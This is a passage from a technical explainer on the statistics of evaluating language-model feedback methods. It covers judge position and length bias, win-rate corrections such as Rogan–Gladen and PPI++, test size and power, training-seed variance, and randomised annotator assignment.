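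Suppose the new arm gives the better response in 60% of comparisons, but the judge picks whichever response comes first in half of all comparisons. If the new arm always comes first, its win rate is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5$, or 80%. If each pair is judged in both orders, the comparisons decided by position become ties, which count as half a win, and the win rate is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25$, or 55%. Swapping the order therefore stops the position bias from favouring either arm, but the measured win rate is still below 60% because half the comparisons carry no information about quality.

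Some judges are much more influenced than others by the order in which they see the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the two positions almost equally often, while GPT-5.4 was about 8 points away from an even split and Qwen 3 8B about 19. Repeating a test does not reveal this bias, because a judge can make the same mistakes each time. Qwen's verdicts were nearly identical from one run to the next.

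Long answers seem especially difficult to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-5.2's verdict in 46% of pairs on one dataset and 56% on another. Treating those pairs as ties would turn about half of the comparisons into ties.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for a judge's preference for length or formatting, because both stay with the answer in either position. Length and formatting are also more likely than position to differ between arms, since a new feedback method can easily teach a model to write longer answers or use more lists. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, or the same content with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. A fair judge would call every pair a tie.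 The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted response minus the share for the other one.

| Judge | Longer response | Formatted response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatted answers might be preferred because they are easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare the answers in 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Although the human sample is tiny, the difference is large.

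Norman and colleagues conclude that length is no longer much of a concern. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in both studies and strongly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test, so the difference must come from the tests and not from improvements in newer judges. A correlation across ordinary answers mixes the effect of length with everything else that varies between them, while Soumik's expanded pairs keep the content nearly the same. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of judging instructions and switched off the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

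Human verdicts on the same answers are a better baseline, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer one. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did.

Some benchmarks adjust the win rate for length. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval as an attempt to remove the effect by regression, and regards the bias as a persistent problem all the same. In simplified form, the regression is

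$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much longer the trained model's answer is than its opponent's, $b$ is how strongly the judge responds to length, and $a$ is what remains when the lengths are equal. The adjusted win rate is $\sigma(a)$. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 gives an adjusted win rate of about 53%.

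This adjustment can remove too much. If annotators with fact-checking tools teach a model to include a step that it used to skip, the added step makes the answers both longer and better, and the regression will count part of the improvement as bias. The adjustment also corrects only for length, so any preference the judge has for bullet points will remain. Reporting both the raw and the adjusted win rate makes sense. If a gain appears only in the raw win rate, the developer needs people to check whether the extra text is useful.

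Formatting may have influenced the results of the text-span study, where Llama also fixed formatting errors as it rewrote its responses. The model judge preferred the best arm to the A/B arm by a larger margin than people did. This would be expected if the judge overvalued neat formatting, but the human estimate is too uncertain to confirm it.

### Correcting the win rate

If a developer knows the judge's error rates, the equation for the observed win rate can be solved for the true one:

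$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the error rates from the earlier example, an observed 55% gives $(0.55 - 0.30)/0.50$, or 50%. The developer estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that both people and the judge have decided.

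This formula is unreliable when the judge is little better than guessing, because $J$ is then close to zero and dividing by it turns small errors in the other numbers into huge ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tried it on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and took a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set. $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and the resulting 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The uncorrected win rates were no more reliable, because in several cases their intervals never contained the true value.

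PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, starts from the human verdicts instead:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the win rate from people's judgements in the calibration set, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's win rate on the same comparisons, and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ is the judge's win rate on the rest of the test. Suppose people prefer the new arm in 52% of the calibration set, while the judge prefers it in 58% of that set and in 60% of the rest. The judge's six-point bias cancels because it is present in both of its figures. The two-point rise suggests that the calibration set was, by chance, slightly unfavourable to the new arm. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate rises from 52% to 53%.

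PPI++ sets $\lambda$, the weight on the judge's verdicts, to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human verdicts. On the Arena votes, the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, about a third as wide as those from Rogan–Gladen. But each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, and those votes alone would give intervals roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so the judge removed none of the uncertainty in the human sample.

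PPI++ fails when the calibration set doesn't resemble the test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose the true win rate is 50% on the test but 75% in the calibration set, perhaps because the developer reused comparisons from an earlier project. The judge's win rate would be 60% on the test and 75% in the calibration set. With $\lambda = 1$, the PPI++ estimate would be $75 + (60 - 75)$, or 60%, and a smaller $\lambda$ would move it closer to 75%. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 50%, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the calibration set, and those are the same on the test.

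*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can go badly wrong. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, marked each answer right or wrong, so the results are differences in accuracy rather than win rates, but the formulas are the same.

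| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, Gemma was truly ahead, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the shared correction made the error more than twice as large. Its 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so the wrong answer also looked certain. The reason is simple. If both models have the same $q_0$ and $q_1$ in the formula, the difference between their corrected scores is

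$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

For any judge better than guessing, $J$ is between 0 and 1, so a shared correction can enlarge the raw gap but cannot change its sign. The judge's $J$ was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33 in the table.

Separate calibration sets solve only part of the problem. With them, Rogan–Gladen gave an interval from −64 to +53 points for biology, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to show which method is better. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead threefold. No formula does well when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

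Two arms trained from one base model will usually be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's error rates may differ less between them. A developer can't assume this, because the new method may have changed the features that cause the judge's errors. If each arm is compared with a reference model, the developer needs separate human verdicts for each arm. If the arms are compared with each other, human verdicts on a single random sample of those comparisons are enough, because they show how often the judge errs in favour of each arm.

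### People or models as judges

Mikhailov and colleagues paid human annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each comparison took 12 minutes, so each one cost $5. That included written reasons on five criteria, so a simple vote would cost less. The configurations Soumik recommends, which include position swapping, cost about 0.1 cents per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. At these prices, $1,000 buys 200 human comparisons or at least 66,000 from a model.

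Developers often justify using model judges, which are cheaper than human ones, by pointing out that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 60.5% of the time. But the agreement rate does not show whether a judge favours one method. Suppose people prefer each method half the time. A judge that agrees with them 80% of the time when they prefer the first method (a sensitivity of 0.8) and 70% of the time when they prefer the second (a specificity of 0.7) agrees with them 75% of the time overall, and so does a judge with 0.75 for both. Yet the first method's win rate is 55% under the first judge and the correct 50% under the second.

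Agreement figures also vary with how researchers calculate them. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't account for all of it, because even if two judges would agree half the time by luck, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain the rest, since the 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them.

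Because every correction needs human verdicts, a developer could skip the model judge and use those verdicts directly. Lee and colleagues calculated that, with a large calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the human verdicts alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. This assumes that the true win rate is 50%, the judge is equally accurate in both directions, and its verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where judging seems to be easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

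PPI++ can work with a less accurate judge, because it can give a weak judge little weight. It is the better choice for most comparisons of feedback methods, as long as the calibration set is a random sample of the test itself. The model judge is useful on its own for early screening, when a developer wants to drop the weakest of many ideas and can tolerate some mistakes.

Human judges can also favour one arm. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between two anonymous models, and a feedback study should likewise hide which arm wrote each answer and randomise the order. The judges should not be the annotators who labelled the training data, because one arm may have learned those annotators' personal tastes, which is the human equivalent of preference leakage. Blinding does not stop judges from learning to recognise an arm that always writes in bullet points, or from preferring an answer that merely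 pleases them.

A developer who can afford only a few hundred human verdicts should use them for direct comparisons between the two arms. Comparing each arm with a reference model instead would split the verdicts between two calibration sets and make each arm's correction less certain.

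## How large a difference noise alone can produce

Even with a perfect judge, the same two models would get a different win rate on another set of prompts, and training again on the same data would produce slightly different models. Either source of variation can make two equally good feedback methods look unequal. A developer can estimate the variation due to prompts from a single test, but has to repeat the training to estimate the variation due to training.

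### How many prompts a test needs

A test covers a small sample of the prompts that people might type. Suppose a model would win a share $p$ of comparisons across all of them. Each comparison in the test scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and these scores have a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides that variance by $n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one, is the square root of the result:

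$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With one comparison on each of $n$ prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. The measured win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. With 40 prompts, the number in the text-span study's human test, this 95% margin is about ±15 points. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, according to *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which reduces the margin to ±3.5 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many prompts.

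The formula overstates the error when many comparisons end in ties, because ties score one half, which makes the scores vary less than they would with only wins and losses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the spread of the actual scores, which avoids this problem. But ties don't make a test more informative. If position swapping turns half of the comparisons into ties, the standard error falls by about 30%, while a true lead shrinks by half.

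Before running a test, a developer also needs to know its power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%. To count as statistically significant at the 5% level, a measured win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. It will clear that bar 80% of the time only if the true win rate is a further 0.84 standard errors out. The true gap $\delta$ therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

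$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 independent comparisons, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805 prompts, is large enough to detect 55% but would detect 52% only about one time in five. At that size, only measured win rates above about 53.5% are significant, so a true win rate of 52% can reach significance only when the measurement is at least about 1.5 points too high. Developers who publish only their significant results from small tests will therefore tend to report gains that shrink when someone repeats the work.

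### Giving both arms the same prompts

Those figures assume that the judge compares the two arms directly. If the judge instead compares each arm with a reference model, the developer has to subtract one win rate from the other, and both contain noise. With 1,000 different prompts for each arm, the 95% margin for the difference is ±4.4 points.

Giving both arms the same 1,000 prompts usually reduces this. If a prompt is one that the reference model answers badly, both arms are likely to win on it, and the advantage cancels. To benefit, the developer has to subtract the scores prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error from those differences. If $A$ and $B$ are the two arms' scores on a prompt, then

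$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

where the covariance is positive if the arms tend to win on the same prompts. Suppose both arms win about half of their comparisons and get different verdicts on a quarter of the prompts. The difference is then +1 or −1 on 25% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.25. With 1,000 prompts, the margin falls from ±4.4 points to ±3.1. The correlation between the arms' scores in this example is 0.5, and pairing halves the variance. (Miller's own example for a correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of only one third, but his formula gives one half.)

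Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked how much pairing helps on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For scores near 50% on a test with $n$ questions, that is $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. The tests all had right and wrong answers, so this may not hold for win rates. Pairing would also help more if the two models being compared are more alike than Wang's pairs, as may well be the case when both are trained from the same base model.

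Sampling several answers to each prompt can reduce the noise further, because a model may give a good answer once and a poor one the next time. According to Wang, two models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over several answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

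Averaging several answers to each prompt can't remove the noise that comes from which prompts were drawn. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with using one answer per question, averaging two removes a third of the variance and averaging four removes half, but no number of answers removes more than two-thirds. In this case, having the model always give its most likely answer leaves as much variance as a single sampled answer, and averaging can no longer reduce it.

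For the same reason, rerunning a test on the same prompts is a poor way to estimate its error. Wang imagines two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, and that each give the same answers every time they take the test. Repeating the test would give the same two scores, but with another 100 questions, either score could easily change by 5.

### Several judgements on one prompt

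A developer with only 200 prompts might collect five verdicts on each and treat them as 1,000 comparisons. But verdicts on one prompt tend to agree, because they concern the same question and often the same two answers. With $m$ verdicts on each of $n$ prompts and a correlation of $\rho$ between verdicts on the same prompt, the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative is

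$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 333 independent ones, and the margin is ±5.4 points instead of ±3.1. Miller found a larger difference on DROP, a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

The remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks a model each question in several paraphrases, then estimates the error in its results by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly resampled whole prompts.

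Adding prompts reduces only the noise that comes from prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows with Chatbot Arena data that ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value less and less often as a test grows. This happens because the intervals narrow but still leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. An interval that ignores variation between training runs has the same problem.

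### When identical training runs give different models

A test on prompts, however large, compares two particular models. To compare two feedback methods, a developer needs to know whether other models trained in the same way would differ similarly. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seeds. On one test, the differences were statistically significant more often than chance would predict, so a significant result there could come from the seed alone.

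In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and spent weeks building better training data to raise its accuracy. Late in the project, they repeated one training run with only the seed changed. Three runs that were identical except for the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

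The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. With a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs each arm needs to detect a difference of $\Delta$ is

$$R \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted 90% power, so 1.28 replaces 0.84. They would need about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. For 80% power, they would need about 8 and 30 runs per arm, respectively.

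These figures are rough, because three runs are too few to estimate precisely how much runs vary. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores also look more like the result of an occasional failure than of steady variation. In the low run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. If one run in three fails like this, an average over a few runs depends mostly on how many of those runs failed.

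Other results from the same three runs hardly varied. Every model reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. One difference in accuracy, a 6.9-point gap between training recipes, was also reliable. It was no larger than the gap between identical runs, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it from 15 separately trained models, and chance would rarely produce such a consistent difference ($p = 0.0008$).

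Several preference-tuning studies report much less variation. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model three times with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and three times with their own method, GAPO. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses three seeds, and compares DPO on ordinary preference labels with a version that uses graded scores. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a range of methods.

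| Training | Test | Runs per method | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on Greek reasoning (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | Greek questions | 3 | 4.4 |
| SimPO (Cho and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| GAPO (Cho and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Two versions of DPO (*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*) | Two benchmarks | 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
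| DPO and three related methods (Li) | School mathematics | 3 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

The evidence doesn't support the idea that preference tuning is more stable than supervised training. In a larger experiment, Li trained the same model with 20 preference-tuning losses, five times each, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 0.6 in one of Li's experiments and 2.3 in the other. Supervised training can also vary a lot on small models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless instructions with five different seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of 440 harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

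A developer has to measure the variation for their own model, training method and test, because a figure from another project could be several times too low.

Measurements of seed noise can fail because the seeds have no effect. Li at first got exactly 51.18% from DPO with three different seeds. The training software was ignoring the seed when it ordered the data, so the three runs were identical. After the bug was fixed, the runs differed and their average was 49.08%. Scores that match to two decimal places are a sign that the seeds are not working. It also helps to compare two runs of the same arm, using the same judge and prompts as in the main test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from one model. If the gain from a new feedback method is no larger than the gap between two identically trained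 models, there is little reason to believe it.

### Combining prompts and runs

Chance differences between runs and between prompts are separate, so their variances add. Suppose each arm has $R$ runs and the test has $n$ prompts. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the win rate between identical runs, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between the arms. Then

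$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}$$

The 2 is there because both arms have runs that vary. The prompts need no 2 because $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ already describes a difference.

Suppose each arm has five runs, the run standard deviation is 1.5 points, and the prompt standard deviation is 50 points, which is the value for direct comparisons near 50%. With 1,000 prompts, the squared standard error is $0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4$, so the standard error is 1.84 points. The smallest effect the developer can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times that, or about 5.2 points. With 4,000 prompts, the smallest detectable effect is about 3.5 points. Adding prompts doesn't reduce the 0.9 from the runs, so with five runs per arm the smallest detectable effect can't fall below about 2.7 points.

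| Runs per arm | 1,000 prompts | 4,000 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The table assumes one verdict per prompt, so with five runs per arm and 1,000 prompts, each pair of runs would answer 200 prompts. If every run answers every prompt, averaging the verdicts on each prompt lowers the prompt standard deviation, and somewhat smaller effects become detectable.

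These figures are a little too low because they treat the run standard deviation as known. If a developer has to estimate it from the same five runs per arm, the minimum rises from 2.7 to about 3.0 points. There is also a smaller error in the other direction. When models sample their answers at random, even equally good models get slightly different scores. The measured run-to-run variation therefore includes some answer noise, which the prompt term counts again. Testing one model several times shows how much of the variation is answer noise.

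The formula also helps interpret published results that rest on single runs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the 7.8-point AlpacaEval lead of choices over converted ratings had a standard error of about 2.1 from the test questions alone. If identical runs varied by 1.5 points, the full standard error would be about 3.0, and the lead would still be significant. If they varied by 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, the full standard error would be about 6.6, and the lead could easily be due to chance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* doesn't report how much its runs vary, so readers can't tell which figure is closer.

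### Resampling over both runs and prompts

When the scores are too complicated for a formula, as with Elo ratings fitted to several models, the developer can use the bootstrap, which estimates noise by repeatedly redrawing the data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes the Multi-Bootstrap, a version for experiments with several training runs. The developer draws $R$ runs at random from the $R$ runs of each arm, allowing repeats, and then draws $n$ prompts from the $n$ in the test in the same way, keeping all the verdicts on each prompt together. The developer then calculates the difference between the arms on the redrawn data, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

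*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes a similar procedure that estimates the range of scores a single newly trained model might get. The procedure redraws the test data separately for every run and pools all the resulting scores into one interval. Because it doesn't average the runs, extra runs don't make the interval narrower. The interval is useful to someone about to train one model and release it, but the Multi-Bootstrap is the right choice for deciding which method is better on average.

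No resampling method can make up for having very few runs. With three runs per arm, the bootstrap's estimate of the noise between runs is about 18% too low on average, because it can only redraw those three scores. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) used four matched runs per setting and treats its intervals as descriptions of those runs only. With four pairs, even if a new method wins them all, a sign test, which counts only which side won each pair, gives $p = 0.125$. It takes six wins out of six to get $p$ below 0.05.

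Matching runs by seed can make a comparison more precise when only the labels differ between arms. The two runs then see the same prompts and responses in the same order, so they may share some of their random variation. In the study by Cho and colleagues, which compared training methods on the same data, GAPO led SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on the three seeds. The 95% interval for the average lead of 3.07 points is about 0.2 to 5.9 if the runs are treated as unrelated, and about 1.4 to 4.7 if they are matched. Neither interval includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which were the same 805 for all six models, so the real uncertainty is greater. When a feedback method also changes the responses, the two runs no longer see the same data, and there is less reason to expect matching to help.

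### Reporting the best of many results

These calculations assume that the developer makes one comparison and reports it. Someone who tries many feedback methods and reports the best will find an apparent gain much more often. If 19 new methods are all exactly as good as the old one and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Testing a single method on five unrelated benchmarks and reporting whichever looks best gives a 23% chance of a false result.

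In Li's experiment with 20 losses, the best alternative beat ordinary DPO by 4.12 points ($p = 0.013$), and the next best by 3.85 points ($p = 0.019$). On its own, either could have been the main result of a paper. But Li accounted for the number of comparisons with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by that number. With 19 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0026, so neither improvement is significant. The only significant difference was for a loss that did worse than DPO.

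But this doesn't show that the other losses are all equally good. Li states that five runs per loss give 80% power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. The actual power is about 20%, even at the uncorrected threshold. Reaching 80% would take about 26 runs per loss. With the correction, five runs can reliably detect only effects of more than three standard deviations. Some of the losses could be several points better than DPO, and the experiment would probably have missed the difference.

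Correcting for 19 comparisons raises the smallest detectable effect by nearly 40%, so a developer needs almost twice as much data to detect the same gain. It is usually better to screen ideas in small experiments, choose one or two, and test those with new runs and new prompts. The final comparison then needs little or no correction, because it excludes the lucky results that influenced the choice.

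In their main table, Cho and colleagues report a score of 35.7 for GAPO, from the seed they used while developing the method. On three new seeds, GAPO averaged 34.5, and none reached 35.7. SimPO's score also fell on the new seeds, but by less, so GAPO's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 3.1. Drops of this size could be chance, but they are what one would expect after choosing settings that happened to work well with one seed. The new average is the better estimate of what another developer would get.

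Choosing between saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, can also produce a difference from noise alone. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model on a set of science questions, and the scores spanned 1.7 points. A developer who takes the highest-scoring checkpoint from the new arm and the final one from the old arm could report a gain of a point or so without any improvement. Both arms therefore need the same rule for picking a checkpoint.

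### Whether repeated training is too expensive

Training every model five times is often too expensive for the largest models and for long reinforcement learning runs. This common objection is much less convincing for the small models that most studies of feedback methods use. Li's roughly 240 training runs, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, cost about $705 in total, or about $3 each. The labels cost far more ($13,000 for 10,000 human preference pairs, at the price Banerjee and colleagues assumed), but the developer only has to buy them once to use them in every run.

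Extra runs can also be a better use of money than extra verdicts. With one run per arm and a run standard deviation of 1.5 points, going from 1,000 prompts to 4,000 lowers the smallest detectable effect from 7.4 points to 6.3. At the $5 per human comparison that Mikhailov and colleagues paid, the 3,000 additional verdicts would cost $15,000. Training four more models per arm with the original 1,000 prompts lowers the smallest detectable effect to 5.2 points, and would cost $800 even at $100 per run. If a model judge is used instead, at about a cent per comparison, the developer can easily afford both.

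A developer who has saved the last few checkpoints of a run can also find out which benchmarks are especially noisy without any new training. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in the order of the data. Benchmarks on which those models' scores varied a lot were also the ones on which scores varied a lot across the last checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Averaging the scores of those checkpoints also reduces the noise. In one of Wang's examples, averaging over five checkpoints raised one model's lead over another from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

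Checkpoints are a weaker substitute for measuring how much a feedback method's results vary across runs. Heineman and colleagues studied pretraining, which lasts far longer than a typical DPO run, and a strong correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of noise are equally large. Comparing checkpoints would also miss a failure like the one in the Greek study. The last few checkpoints of the run that scored 68.7 might well have had similar scores, which wouldn't have shown that the same recipe usually gives 76.

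Another option is to repeat the experiment on a small model and train the large one only once. This helps discard weak ideas, but the results may not carry over to the large model. In Li's study, SimPO was the worst of five methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, solving 39% of the mathematics problems, and the best on the 7-billion-parameter model, solving 86%. The larger models' results were in effect from single runs, because the seed bug affected them too, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be chance.

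A developer who can train only one large model with each feedback method can still report a useful result, as long as the claim is about those two models. To draw a conclusion about the methods themselves, the developer has to assume a value for the variation between training runs. If that variation is 1.5 points and the test has 1,000 prompts, the scores of models trained with two equally good methods will differ by up to about 5 points in 95% of experiments.

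## Whether the labels themselves caused the gain

Even when a gain is too large to be noise, the feedback method may have contributed little to it. Different people may have labelled the two datasets, or training on the new data may have improved the model regardless of the labels. Randomly assigning annotators to the two methods addresses the first problem, and training another model on the new data with shuffled labels tests for the second.

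### Who labels

Suppose a developer invites annotators to try a new fact-checking tool, and the most careful ones volunteer. If the volunteers pick the better response 80% of the time with or without the tool, and everyone else does so 70% of the time, the labels made with the tool will be ten percentage points more accurate even though it had no effect. The same thing happens when experts use the new method and crowdworkers use the old one. The problem is harder to notice when the developer collects the new data months after the old, because the screening tests and instructions have often improved by then.

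With random assignment, the developer recruits one group of people and uses a computer to assign each person a method. The people using each method are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. People should agree to take part before they learn which method they will use, or they may sort themselves again. They can also sort themselves by quitting. If the new method is tedious and careless annotators give up halfway, those who remain will be unusually careful, so the developer should report how many people quit under each method.

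Expertise can be part of the new method, for example if only doctors can use a medical checklist. But if crowdworkers can use it too, the developer can randomly assign the people in each group to the old or new method, and measure the effects of the checklist and the expertise separately.

### Two experiments with random assignment

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested whether models learn more from questions that people write to fool a model. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. BERT and ELECTRA are older language models, which here had to find the answer in a short passage. The 741 crowdworkers wrote over 150,000 questions about the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The project took seven months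 and cost about $50,000.

The researchers also matched the amount of data. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into one training set, two randomly chosen adversarial questions went into another, and two ordinary questions went into a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They trained several models ten times on each set. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a stronger model based on BERT, gave exactly the right answer.

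| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: all adversarial questions | Test: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| Random adversarial questions | 48.0% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9% | 67.0% | 74.4% |

On the questions that had fooled BERT, training on random adversarial questions added 5.1 points, and keeping only the successful ones added another 1.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from people trying to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded. But adversarial training made RoBERTa worse on ordinary questions, and models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse on a collection of twelve other datasets.

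The data also affected how much training runs varied. The standard deviation of BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions across runs was 10.0 points when BERT trained on questions that had fooled it, and 0.5 points when it trained on ordinary ones. A developer therefore has to measure seed variation separately for each arm.

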